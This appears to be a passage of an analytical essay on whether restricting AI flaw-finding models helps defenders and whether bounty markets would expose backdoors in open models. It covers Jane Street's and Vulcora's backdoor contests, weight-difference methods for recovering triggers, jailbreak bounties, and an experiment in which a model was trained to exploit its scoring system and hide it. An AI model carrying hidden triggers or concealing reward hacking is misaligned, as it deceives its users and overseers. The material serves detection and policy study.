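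VulnCheck's figure is probably too low. Anthropic's (2026) dashboard for the same day lists 5,087 reported flaws, of which maintainers had patched 629, or 12%. Cornelißen (2026) explains in *Glasswing* that the dashboard counts every reported flaw that maintainers have since fixed, whether or not they answered the report, while VulnCheck counted only entries marked "fixed" in the ledger. The counting method also affects the trend. VulnCheck found only 15 new fixes between September and November, while the dashboard's total rose by 208, from 421 to 629.

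Many of the reports were also recent. By 22 May, maintainers had patched 97 of 1,596 reported flaws, or 6%, according to the dashboard figures quoted in Openwall (2026). The number of reports more than tripled over the next five months, and maintainers had little time to deal with the newest ones. If all 629 patches by November were for flaws reported by May, maintainers would have patched about 39% of that early group. The true share must be lower, since they have surely fixed some of the later reports too.

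Some of the unfixed entries may not need fixing. Anthropic sent 3,225 of the 5,087 reports directly to maintainers without an outside firm checking them first, and says these may include false alarms. Poireault reports that Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the very widely used data-transfer program curl, had assessed 34 of the 45 reports he received. He judged that 19 weren't vulnerabilities and that six were minor ones. Curl is unusually well tested, so reports about neglected software might be right more often. But maintainers of other software also disagree with Claude about severity. *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) reports that among flaws both had rated, Claude called 91.5% high or critical and maintainers called 51.3% high or critical.

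Human review is the bottleneck both for those who report vulnerabilities and for the maintainers who receive the reports. Anthropic's *An opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) says the company had found over 29,000 possible vulnerabilities by October but had reviewed only about 6,000 by hand. Maintainers, many of them volunteers, then have to read the reports. Careful reporting seems to help a lot. Cornelißen runs a much smaller AI project that checks every finding and attaches evidence before contacting anyone. Maintainers had fixed 80% of the 120 flaws it had reported in 15 programs.

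AI could in principle write the patches as well. In *Frontier Models’ Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet tested ChatGPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 on six serious and complicated vulnerabilities. They counted a patch as successful only if it blocked every known way to exploit the flaw and didn't wrongly change how the program behaved. Both models rarely succeeded. Often they blocked one way to exploit the flaw but left another open, or added a check that passed the tests without fixing the cause. The models would probably do better on simpler flaws, but a skilled programmer still has to check their patches.

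### Whether the patch arrives in time

A patch helps only those who install it before an attack. Somewhat reassuringly, VulnCheck knew of attackers exploiting only two (0.45%) of the 442 published vulnerabilities it could credit to Anthropic. With so few cases, the underlying rate could be anywhere from about 0.1% to 1.6%.

This low rate doesn't show that defenders usually patch flaws before attackers can exploit them. Attackers may have had no use for most of these flaws. The count also leaves out attacks that nobody noticed and flaws that attackers found themselves and kept secret. If attackers do ignore nearly all newly discovered flaws, that weakens both sides' arguments, because giving attackers a better tool for finding flaws does less harm and fixing most of the flaws does less good.

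An expert used to need hours or more to work out from a patch which flaw it fixed, which gave everyone else time to update. Louis Nyffenegger of the security training company PentesterLab (2026) argues that AI has removed most of that delay. He gives two examples from July 2026, one in Fastjson, a component of many Java programs, and one in WordPress, the software behind many websites. In both cases, other people built working attacks before the original researchers had published the details. Maintainers used to hide a security fix among hundreds of unrelated changes, but a model can read all of them. Nyffenegger still thinks AI has given defenders an advantage, because they can keep improving their code every week.

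Much software never gets a patch. In *Cybersecurity in the Age of Instant Software*, Schneier points to internet-connected cameras, refrigerators and industrial equipment, which often have no security team behind them and sometimes can't be updated. Large organisations also delay updates because a bad one could break systems they depend on. Schneier expects defenders to have the advantage in the long run, when AI checks code before release, but he expects a more dangerous period first.

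### Whether finding flaws makes software safer

Even if a maintainer fixes every flaw the tools find and everyone installs the patches, attacks might not become much harder. Eric Rescorla raised this doubt in *Is Finding Security Holes a Good Idea?* (2005). If a program has a huge number of flaws, fixing one barely reduces an attacker's chance of finding another, while announcing it endangers everyone who hasn't updated. Rescorla looked at how quickly people discovered vulnerabilities in several products as they aged. The rate should have fallen if the flaws were running out, but the data showed no clear decline.

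Mozilla believes that AI changes this. The Next Web's *Mozilla patched 271 Firefox bugs found by Anthropic’s Mythos* quotes Firefox's chief technology officer, Bobby Holley, as saying that the defects are "finite" and that defenders can "finally find them all". Mozilla also said it hadn't seen any flaw that an elite human researcher couldn't have found. If so, a tool that finds most of what an expert could find might exhaust the supply of flaws, which human researchers could never do working on one at a time.

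When a model stops finding flaws, it may only have reached its own limit, and a better model could find many more. Earlier in 2026, Mozilla fixed 22 security bugs that Claude Opus 4.6 had found in Firefox. Two versions later, Mythos Preview found 271 more. The second search may also have covered more of the code, so the comparison isn't exact. If still stronger models find far fewer flaws in Firefox than Mythos did, that would be better evidence that few remain.

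Treating the release of a powerful model like the announcement of a software flaw raises another problem. In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (2020), Toby Shevlane and Allan Dafoe argued that AI researchers had borrowed too much from the debate about software disclosure. Publishing a software flaw often favours defenders because the maker can write one fix and send it to everybody. In other fields, the effect of publishing depends on whether attackers would have learned the same thing anyway, and whether a good defence exists and can spread. They warned against assuming that publication favours defenders in AI. For example, no update can make people immune to a convincing faked voice.

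A model that finds software flaws is closer to the software case than most AI is, because patches for the flaws it finds are at least possible. But while reporting a flaw to the software's maker discloses only that flaw, usually with time to fix it, releasing a flaw-finding model makes an unknown number of flaws in every program easier to find on the same day, including in equipment that nobody can patch.

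### A simple model of the trade-off

A little algebra shows how the argument's steps are related. Let *r* be the share of flaws that defenders would fix in time if everyone had full access to the tool. Let *a* and *d* be the shares of attackers and defenders who keep access under a restriction. Assume that harm is proportional to both the number of attackers with the tool and the share of flaws left unfixed.

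With full access, every attacker has the tool and 1 − r of the flaws remain, so harm is 1 − r. With the restriction, defenders fix only dr of the flaws, but only a of the attackers can look for the rest, so harm is a(1 − dr). The restriction lowers harm when

a(1 − dr) < 1 − r

which is the same as

r < (1 − a) / (1 − ad)

Suppose the restriction stops one attacker in ten and half of all defenders, so that a = 0.9 and d = 0.5. These invented numbers seem unfavourable to the restriction, but it still lowers harm if defenders would otherwise have fixed less than about 18% of the flaws. The table shows the results for the repair rates above.

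| Source of the repair rate | r | Harm with full access | Harm with restriction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's ledger, entries marked fixed | 0.04 | 0.96 | 0.88 |
| Anthropic's dashboard, all known patches | 0.12 | 0.88 | 0.85 |
| Upper limit for flaws reported by May | 0.39 | 0.61 | 0.72 |
| Cornelißen's project | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.54 |

At the ledger's repair rate, the restriction cuts harm by 8%. If defenders would fix 80% of flaws, the same restriction makes harm 2.7 times as great because it prevents so many repairs. The critics' argument is therefore much stronger for well-run software than for the open-source programs in Anthropic's ledger. The dashboard's overall rate and the upper limit for the early reports fall on opposite sides of the line between reducing and increasing harm, so the ledger figures can't settle whether the restriction helps, even if the invented values of a and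 d are right.

If a = 1, the restriction stops no attackers and can only do harm, which is the situation the critics describe. If d = 1, every defender keeps access, and the restriction always helps unless defenders would have fixed everything anyway. Glasswing was an attempt to get close to d = 1 for the most important software.

The model assumes that all attackers are equally harmful, but the ones a restriction stops are probably the least capable. If the excluded tenth would have caused only 3% of the harm, a is effectively 0.97 and the break-even point falls to about 6%, so a restriction would do more harm than good at the dashboard's rate of 12%. The model also assumes that all defenders are equally important. If the half who keep access look after software that accounts for 90% of the possible harm, d is effectively 0.9 and, with a back at 0.9, the break-even point rises to 53%.

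The equation also leaves out time. Attackers who lack a tool today may have an equivalent in a few months, so a restriction can still delay them even if *a* eventually reaches 1. How much the delay helps depends on how many flaws defenders fix during it. Other omitted factors favour the critics. For example, defenders use these models to investigate break-ins as well as to find flaws, as Hugging Face did, and the equation doesn't count that benefit.

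No one measured r under the conditions the model describes. The fixes in the ledger came from one company's reports, made while access to its best AI model was limited. If every maintainer had that AI model, some would find and fix flaws in their own software faster. But they might also receive many more reports from strangers using the same tool, and fall further behind.

### What remains of the argument

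Restricting a security tool can also help defenders, if the right ones are exempt. Anthropic kept Mythos Preview from the public but gave Mozilla access, and Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in Firefox before attackers could use the model to find them.

The critics' argument is stronger when applied to bans on open-weight models that are already public. Attackers can keep using their copies, while companies that obey the law have to delete theirs. Such a ban would do almost nothing to stop hacking, though it might still make sense for another reason, such as worries about the quality of the code a model writes.

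Safeguards that block all hacking work are harder to judge. They somewhat hinder attackers who use commercial services, though a skilled attacker may find a jailbreak or switch to an open model. They also hinder investigators during emergencies. Providers could reduce this problem by approving defenders in advance.

Delaying the release of a model's weights is more promising, provided defenders can use the model during the delay and have the staff to fix the flaws it finds. Z.ai's two-week delay for GLM-5.3 was probably too short for most defenders. Six weeks after Glasswing began, maintainers had patched only 6% of the flaws Anthropic had reported to them.

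## Whether a market would expose hidden behaviour in models

Mozilla and the maintainers in Anthropic's ledger got their flaw reports free. Often somebody pays for such discoveries, and some people expect the same with AI models. They argue that if a popular model had a backdoor, the trigger would be worth a lot of money, so people would look for it, and whoever found it would sell or publish it. Nobody has publicly shown a planted backdoor in a major open model, so they conclude that there probably isn't one.

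The market for ordinary software flaws exposes many of them, but it also keeps some secret for years because some buyers want to use the flaws rather than have them repaired.

### Who pays for software flaws

Many companies pay for reports of vulnerabilities in their products so they can fix them, often through standing offers called bug bounties. In October 2025 Apple raised its top reward to $2 million, before bonuses, for a chain of flaws that would let an attacker take over an iPhone the way commercial spyware does. Most rewards are far smaller. At the Pwn2Own contest, researchers break into products in front of judges, and the makers then receive the details. According to Backlist's *Pwn2Own Berlin 2026 exploited Codex, Cursor, and LM Studio* (2026), participants earned about $1.3 million for 47 vulnerabilities, or roughly $28,000 per vulnerability.

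Brokers buy flaws to resell, mostly to governments that want to read a suspect's messages or get into another country's networks. In 2024 the broker Crowdfense offered between $5 million and $7 million for a way into an iPhone. Its customers may lose what they bought as soon as the maker patches the flaw, so they pay for secrecy as well as the discovery. Criminals buy flaws too, though many find it cheaper to attack people who haven't installed old patches.

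A buyer who will leave the flaw unrepaired may therefore offer a researcher much more than the maker, who will fix it. Many researchers still go to the maker because they want public credit, dislike what a government might do with the flaw, or worry about the law.

Selling a flaw is also awkward. The economist Kenneth Arrow pointed out in 1962 that a buyer can't judge the value of information before seeing it, and has no need to pay for it afterwards. Charlie Miller, a security researcher who had worked for the National Security Agency (NSA), described running into this problem in *The Legitimate Vulnerability Market* (2007). Miller sold a flaw in a Linux program to a US government agency for $50,000, with little idea of the going price. His attempt to sell a flaw in PowerPoint fell through because Microsoft patched the flaw first.

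A working exploit makes a flaw easier to sell because the seller can demonstrate it on a phone the buyer supplies without explaining how it works, although a buyer who records everything may figure it out. Some brokers pay in instalments that stop if the flaw becomes public, which gives the seller a reason to keep quiet after the sale.

### How long a secret lasts

A secret flaw loses its value if somebody else finds and reports it. Two studies from 2017 estimated how often this rediscovery happens, with quite different results.

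In *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart of the RAND Corporation studied more than 200 exploits that a private group had collected over 14 years. On average, the flaw behind an exploit stayed out of public view for 6.9 years. A quarter of the flaws stayed secret for less than a year and a half, and another quarter for more than nine and a half years. In a typical year, outsiders discovered and disclosed about 5.7% of the group's secret flaws.

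In *Taking Stock*, Trey Herr, Bruce Schneier and Christopher Morris studied more than 4,300 reported vulnerabilities in products such as Chrome, Firefox and Android. They estimated that between 15% and 20% of vulnerabilities were also reported by a second person within a year.

The studies measured different things. People who report bugs to the same browser maker often use similar tools at the same time, so they tend to find the same flaws. The private group may have chosen flaws that it expected others to miss. Neither study could count rediscoveries that the second finder kept secret, so both probably undercount. If the yearly rate stayed constant, the chance that somebody else would find a flaw within five years would be about 25% at RAND's rate and between 56% and 67% at the other study's. AI may raise the rate, because two people who use the same model to search the same program will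 often get the same results.

### How governments decide whether to disclose a flaw

A government that learns of a flaw can tell the maker, which protects its own citizens, or keep the flaw for spying. The United States decides through the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, whose rules it published in November 2017. An agency that finds or buys a flaw submits it to a board of representatives from intelligence, law enforcement and civilian departments. They consider how many people use the product, how much harm an attacker could do, how likely others are to find the flaw, and how useful it would be for intelligence. If they can't agree, they vote. The government aims to tell the maker within about a week of a decision to disclose, and the board reconsiders any withheld flaw every year.

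Keeping a flaw secret for a while looks fairly safe if the rediscovery rate is 5.7% a year, but much less safe if it is 20%. Theft can also expose the secret. The NSA used a flaw in Windows for years until hackers stole its exploit, known as EternalBlue, and published it in April 2017. The agency had warned Microsoft, which released a patch in March, but in May the WannaCry attack used the exploit to disable hundreds of thousands of computers that lacked the patch, including many in British hospitals.

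The rules allow exceptions for flaws that an agency has promised a partner or seller to keep secret. The government also publishes little about the results. It has said it disclosed 39 flaws in the 2023 fiscal year, but not how many it kept secret.

Since September 2021, China has required companies to report flaws in their products to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology within two days of learning of them. The rules also bar researchers from giving unpublished details to foreign organisations other than the product's maker. It isn't clear whether a downloadable model counts as a product under them. If it does, a Chinese researcher who found a backdoor in Qwen could tell Alibaba but not an American company that uses the model.

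### Selling a backdoor

Someone who finds an ordinary flaw may be the first to know about it. But whoever plants a backdoor knows the trigger from the start and can write it down, while everyone else has to search for it. Training tends to make triggers imprecise, though, so a searcher may be able to set off the same behaviour with an input that only resembles the trigger.

Whether a search is worth the trouble depends on more than the reward. Let b be the chance that a model has a backdoor, q the chance that a search finds it if it is there, V the payment for finding it and C the cost of searching. On average, the searcher makes money only if

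bqV > C

In a contest, the organisers have planted a backdoor, so searchers know there is one to find. If a search costs $10,000 and has a 10% chance of finding it, the prize must exceed $100,000 for the search to be worthwhile on average. If only one model in a hundred has a backdoor, the prize for the same search must exceed $10 million. A buyer who wants models checked would probably do better to pay for the search whatever it finds, as companies do with audits.

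Someone who finds a trigger can easily demonstrate that it makes a model do something bad. With open weights, the seller can give the trigger to a referee both sides trust, who runs it on the published file and reports whether it works. Showing that somebody planted the behaviour is much harder, since a jailbreak can look exactly the same. A buyer who only wants to attack the model's users may not care about the difference, but a newspaper, a court or a government deciding whether to ban the model would care a lot.

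Several kinds of buyer might want a backdoor's trigger. Companies that run the model would like to know it, but each would rather another company paid. The developer might buy it to repair the model or avoid embarrassment. Whoever planted the backdoor would pay to keep the trigger secret, and a spy agency would pay to use it. Only the companies running the model have a clear interest in telling the public.

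A company can use even an official bug bounty to keep a security problem secret. In 2016 hackers stole data about 57 million Uber riders and drivers. Uber's security chief, Joe Sullivan, arranged to pay them $100,000 through the company's bug bounty programme and had them sign agreements to keep quiet. In 2022 a jury convicted him of obstructing a federal investigation and concealing a crime. The concealment was illegal because the case involved stolen data. A developer that paid a researcher for a backdoor trigger and then kept it secret might not be breaking any law.

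The government also has a strong reason to disclose a planted backdoor. An agency that finds an ordinary flaw can hope that nobody else knows about it. If the NSA found a planted backdoor in a foreign model that American companies use, it would know that at least one other party, quite possibly a hostile one, already had the trigger. However, the agency might learn something by watching who used the trigger, and disclosure would end that.

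A known trigger is easier to block than a jailbreak. If it is one exact phrase, a company can put a filter in front of the model the same day. But publishing the phrase gives it to every attacker, and nobody can recall the copies whose owners don't hear about it. A trigger for a popular open model might therefore stay useful to attackers for years after its discovery, unlike an iPhone exploit, which loses most of its value once Apple sends out a patch.

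### Open and closed searches

Anyone can search an open-weight model for hidden behaviour without permission. They can test millions of inputs on their own machine, and the developer never sees the attempts. They can sell anything they find to anyone.

The owner of a closed model decides who may test it and how, what counts as a finding, how much to pay and whether the finder may publish. The owner can also watch requests as they arrive. One who had planted a backdoor could notice that a tester was getting close, then suspend the account or quietly change the service. An honest owner can use the same powers to give invited testers deeper access than any stranger would get, and can check a report against its training records.

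In an experiment at Anthropic, described in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues trained a model to exploit known errors in the system that scored its answers, and to hide that it was doing so. Four teams then tried to work out what was wrong without knowing how the model had been trained. The three teams that had the weights and training data succeeded, while the fourth, which could only use the model through an API, failed. Because the successful teams had both, the result can't show how much the weights alone would have helped.

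Existing AI bounties pay mostly for flaws other than hidden behaviour in models. Google's programme for its AI products, which began in October 2025, pays up to $30,000 for flaws such as an attack that makes an assistant unlock somebody's front door, but it excludes jailbreaks. In May 2025, Anthropic offered up to $25,000 for a "universal" jailbreak, one that defeats its safeguards on many dangerous questions. Participants at Pwn2Own broke AI tools including the coding assistants Codex and Cursor, but these are programs built around models, and flaws in them are ordinary software flaws.

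OpenAI came closer to paying people to find hidden behaviour. When it released its gpt-oss models in August 2025, it offered $500,000 in prizes for finding new flaws in the smaller one, and listed deception, hidden motivations and sabotage among the subjects. It could do this partly because entrants could run the model themselves.

The price of a flaw can be tiny when flaws are plentiful. The security company Gray Swan ran a jailbreaking contest in which everyone who broke a particular model shared $3,000. One model was broken 1,723 times, so each break earned $1.74. The trigger for a backdoor in a major model would be much scarcer and presumably more expensive, but nobody knows the price because nobody has sold one openly.

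### Jane Street's dormant models

The closest thing to a test of the market argument is a puzzle that the trading firm Jane Street launched in February 2026. The firm planted a backdoor in each of three large models and challenged the public to find the triggers. It wasn't sure anyone could, and advertised $50,000 for the best attempts and write-ups. Planting the backdoors apparently took 20,000 GPU hours, according to *Uncovering Hidden Triggers in Backdoor Models*, an account by one team of entrants.

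Entrants had more help than they would with a real backdoor. They knew each model had one. They could download the complete weights, or use an API that also returned measurements of the models' internal activity. The three models were altered copies of DeepSeek-V3, a public model with 671 billion weights, so entrants could compare them with the original. Jane Street also supplied a much smaller warm-up model, based on Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct.

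The firm announced the winners on 12 May. These are the official answers, as *My attempt at Jane Street's dormant puzzle challenge* and other entrants relay them:

| Model | Trigger | Hidden behaviour | People who found it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warm-up | The first 15 digits of pi | Writes out the golden ratio in English words | About 15 |
| Model 1 | A grid of the characters "O" and "." | Treats the grid as a board in the Game of Life and works out the next one | 3 |
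| Model 2 | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | None |
| Model 3 | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | None |

(The Game of Life is a mathematical game in which the cells of a grid live or die according to how many living neighbours they have.)

One entrant, an astrophysicist by training, began with a rule of using only prompts and the measurements of internal activity. After about a month, this had produced plenty of odd behaviour but no trigger. On the last day the entrant gave up the rule and turned to the weights. The first step was to subtract the original DeepSeek-V3 from each altered model, which showed that Jane Street had changed only certain parts of the attention mechanism. The next was to break each layer's changes into components, using a standard technique called singular value decomposition:

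W − B = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

Here W is a table of weights from the altered model and B is the matching table from the original. The numbers σ₁, σ₂ and so on are the sizes of the components, from largest to smallest. The vector v₁ describes the kind of input that the largest component responds to most strongly, and u₁ describes what that component adds in response. Every token also has a vector, so the entrant could rank the tokens by how closely their vectors matched v₁.

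In three neighbouring layers of Model 1, tokens containing "O" or ".O" filled the top of the list. The entrant gave these lists to Google's Gemini, which soon suggested trying a grid. When the entrant typed in a small one, Model 1 went through it cell by cell, counted neighbours and wrote the next board. Model 2 responded to the same grid as if it were a drawing. Putting "Solve this:" before the grid stopped the behaviour, so an ordinary test could easily have missed it.

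This is good evidence that the weights helped, because the same person failed without them and succeeded with them on the same model. But it comes from only one person, who had learned a lot about the models by then. Like Khilar's method, this one needed a clean original, so it couldn't have caught a backdoor that DeepSeek itself had planted before publishing DeepSeek-V3.

The warm-up was easier. Several entrants multiplied the difference between the altered weights and the original ones. When they made it about five times its normal size, the model began to write out the golden ratio without any trigger. That suggested a mathematical theme, and entrants then guessed pi. The trigger was also broader than Jane Street intended, because the model often reacted to any mention of pi instead of only to 15 particular digits. This probably explains part of the difference between 15 solvers and three.

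Nobody solved the other two models, so participants found the trigger in only one of three large models, even though they had prize money, full weights and a clean original, and knew there was something to find. Three models are far too few to give a rate, and the 95% confidence interval runs from about 1% to 91%. Jane Street's backdoors were also harmless, whereas a backdoor that stole passwords would have victims, one of whom might notice.

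### Wrong answers that looked right

Anyone planning a market may learn more from the failed entries than from the successful ones. In March, Kruger claimed in *Solving the Jane Street Dormant LLM Challenge* (2026) to have found all three triggers. The proposed trigger for Model 1 was the line "Current date: October 2025". With this line in its standing instructions, the model agreed to write "I hate you" a hundred times, which it otherwise refused to do. Other months and years had no effect. Kruger had run thousands of tests and consulted a panel of five AI models. Another entrant replied that Kruger had completely solved the challenge.

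All three answers were wrong, and Kruger said so publicly on the day the results came out. The model had just gone along with what certain prompts suggested. The analysis of the weights had turned up many tokens made of "." and "O", but Kruger had dismissed them as noise and pursued the English word "October" instead.

If one harmless prompt in a hundred makes a model drop a weak refusal, someone who tries 5,000 prompts will find about 50 apparent triggers, and some of them will look meaningful. To correct for that many attempts at the usual 5% significance level, a statistician would require a result that chance alone would produce less than about once in 100,000 attempts.

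*My attempt at Jane Street's dormant puzzle challenge* describes an even more tempting false lead. Asked for a function that checks a user's password, Model 1 normally wrote code that compared scrambled versions of passwords, which is safer if someone steals the database. When the standing instructions contained "Current year: 2025.", it compared the passwords as plain text. This closely resembles the backdoor in *Sleeper Agents*, where a model wrote safe or unsafe code depending on the year. But several other years had the same effect, and so did the word "Hello." The entrant tested these alternatives and concluded that the behaviour might be a false positive, but a seller in a hurry might have reported 2025 as the trigger without testing them.

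Better checks don't always prevent mistakes. *Uncovering Hidden Triggers in Backdoor Models* tentatively proposed a trigger that seemed to make Model 1 repeat the token "ODE". Its checks found no reliable triggers for the proposed behaviours in the original DeepSeek-V3. Searching one altered model for a trigger that would produce another's proposed behaviour also worked much less well. The official answer was still completely different.

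In the contest, Jane Street could settle these claims because it had planted the backdoors. In a real market, nobody could settle them this way unless whoever planted the backdoor confessed. A referee could ask the seller to name the trigger and the behaviour in advance, then test them on new requests and compare the results with those from many similar strings and a clean copy of the model. This would rule out most lucky finds, but it wouldn't distinguish a planted backdoor from an unintended quirk, as the disputed findings about Chinese coding models show.

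### Vulcora's $51,200 challenge

A smaller contest in July 2026 handled the problem of proof more neatly. Vulcora's *A public $51.2K backdoor-recovery challenge* presented seven models, all derived from SmolLM2-135M-Instruct, a very small model from Hugging Face. One was a teaching model with a published trigger, five were decoys, and one had a secret trigger sentence. The prize doubled every day until it reached $51,200 on 20 July.

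Before the contest, Vulcora, a Swedish security company, published a cryptographic commitment to the answer, which was a hash of the answer combined with a long random number. Nobody could work out the answer from the hash, but once Vulcora revealed the answer and the number, anybody could check that it hadn't changed the answer. Researchers could do the same to prove that they knew a trigger on a given date without revealing it. An entrant's answer was easier to prove, because anyone could type the right sentence into the model and see it work. According to Vulcora's *protora-mbd-challenge-3*, a nearly correct sentence would do nothing.

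The doubling prize also gave finders a reason to wait. If winners received the amount on offer the day they claimed it, someone who found the trigger on 16 July could take $3,200 at once or wait four days for $51,200. Waiting one more day paid more on average unless someone else was more likely than not to claim the prize first. Real bounties can create a weaker form of this incentive when finders expect prices to rise.

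Vulcora said that none of the published scanners it could run on these seven models had caught the backdoor, and that a couple had ranked a clean model as more suspicious. This suggests that the scanners were useless here, but gives no good reason to think they were systematically wrong, because a scanner that ranked the models at random would put some clean model above the backdoored one six times out of seven. A commenter on ArianVR's *Backdoor Challenge Announcement* therefore went too far in concluding that such a scanner is worse than having none.

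The company published the answer around 21 July. The headline on Vulcora's Hugging Face page was that the backdoored model had been the least suspicious of the seven. The page mentions no winner, so probably nobody found the sentence.

Even if nobody did, the contest is weak evidence about large models. Entrants had only days, and the prize was small for most of them. Vulcora's backdoor also seems to have been built by hand instead of learned from examples, since the company says it has no learned statistical signature and stops working if the weights are stored less precisely. Many people run compressed copies of models, which store the weights less precisely, so compression alone would probably have disabled the backdoor. The contest does support the narrower claim that someone who edits weights directly can make a trigger that doesn't leak.

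### What it means that nobody has found one

The claim that major open models probably have no backdoors, because nobody has found one, treats a failed search as evidence. It is evidence, but its strength depends on how likely the search was to succeed. Let p be the probability that a model had a backdoor before anyone looked, and s the chance that the search would have found and reported it. There are two ways for a search to find nothing. The backdoor may be there and the search misses it, which has probability p(1 − s), or there may be no backdoor, which has probability 1 − p. Bayes' rule then gives the probability that a backdoor is present after the search:

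P(backdoor | nothing found) = p(1 − s) / [p(1 − s) + (1 − p)]

Suppose that p is 10%, an invented figure. The table shows the effect of searches of different quality.

| Chance that the search would succeed | Probability of a backdoor afterwards |
|---|---|
| 5% | 9.5% |
| 25% | 7.7% |
| 50% | 5.3% |
| 90% | 1.1% |

Finding nothing in a search that would detect a backdoor half the time nearly halves the probability that the model has one. If the search would detect a backdoor only 5% of the time, finding nothing barely changes that probability. In both cases the model "probably" has no backdoor, but this was already true before the search.

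DeepSeek-R1 is a useful case because so many people have examined it. The security company HiddenLayer published an analysis soon after the model came out in early 2025. HiddenLayer tested R1 with jailbreaks, prompt injections and unusual tokens that confuse the model, and warned about the risks of running the code that came with the weights. It found many weaknesses but reported no planted backdoor in the weights. Its tests would have had a fair chance of exposing a model that misbehaved often, but almost no chance of including a trigger like a Game of Life board.

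It helps to consider different kinds of backdoor separately. Suppose the 10% chance of a backdoor consists of a 2% chance of a crude one and an 8% chance of a well-hidden one, and that a search would catch 80% of crude backdoors but only 1% of well-hidden ones. If the search finds nothing, the chance of a crude backdoor falls to about 0.4%, while the chance of a well-hidden one rises very slightly but stays at about 8%. An analysis like HiddenLayer's can therefore make a buyer much more confident that a model has no crude backdoor while providing almost no evidence about well-hidden ones.

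Repeated failed searches lower the probability of hidden behaviour further only if the searches differ. If that probability starts at 10% and each search has a 5% chance of finding hidden behaviour when it exists, 20 failed searches would lower it to 3.8% if they were independent, but only to 9.5% if they were identical. The real figure for a popular model must lie between the two, since researchers borrow each other's methods but also think of new ones.

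The market also affects this calculation, because s includes the chance that a finder reports the backdoor. If a search would find the backdoor half the time, but half the finders would sell it to a buyer who wanted it kept secret, s is only 25% and the probability falls to 7.7% instead of 5.3%. A higher price for secret triggers could therefore make the public record less informative even if more people searched.

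Everyday use can also expose backdoors. Many people have run DeepSeek's models for nearly two years, and an attacker who used a backdoor often would risk somebody noticing. That is decent evidence against a backdoor in regular use, but very weak evidence against one that a government is saving for a war.

The same reasoning applies to closed models, where outsiders have less chance of finding anything. The owner's staff may have a much better chance, but the public learns the result only if the owner publishes it. If an outside search would succeed 20% of the time with the weights and 5% without them, a search that finds nothing lowers the same 10% starting estimate to 8.2% for the open model and 9.5% for the closed one, a small advantage for openness.

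A bounty could measure how often searchers find a backdoor when one is present, which would otherwise be a guess. Software testers sometimes add known errors to a program to see how many their colleagues catch. Similarly, an organiser could plant triggers in some copies of a model, mix them with untouched copies and pay for correct answers. If searchers found eight of ten planted triggers, their success rate for that kind of backdoor would probably be between 44% and 97%. Their failure to find one in an untouched model would then be stronger evidence that it had no backdoor of that kind.
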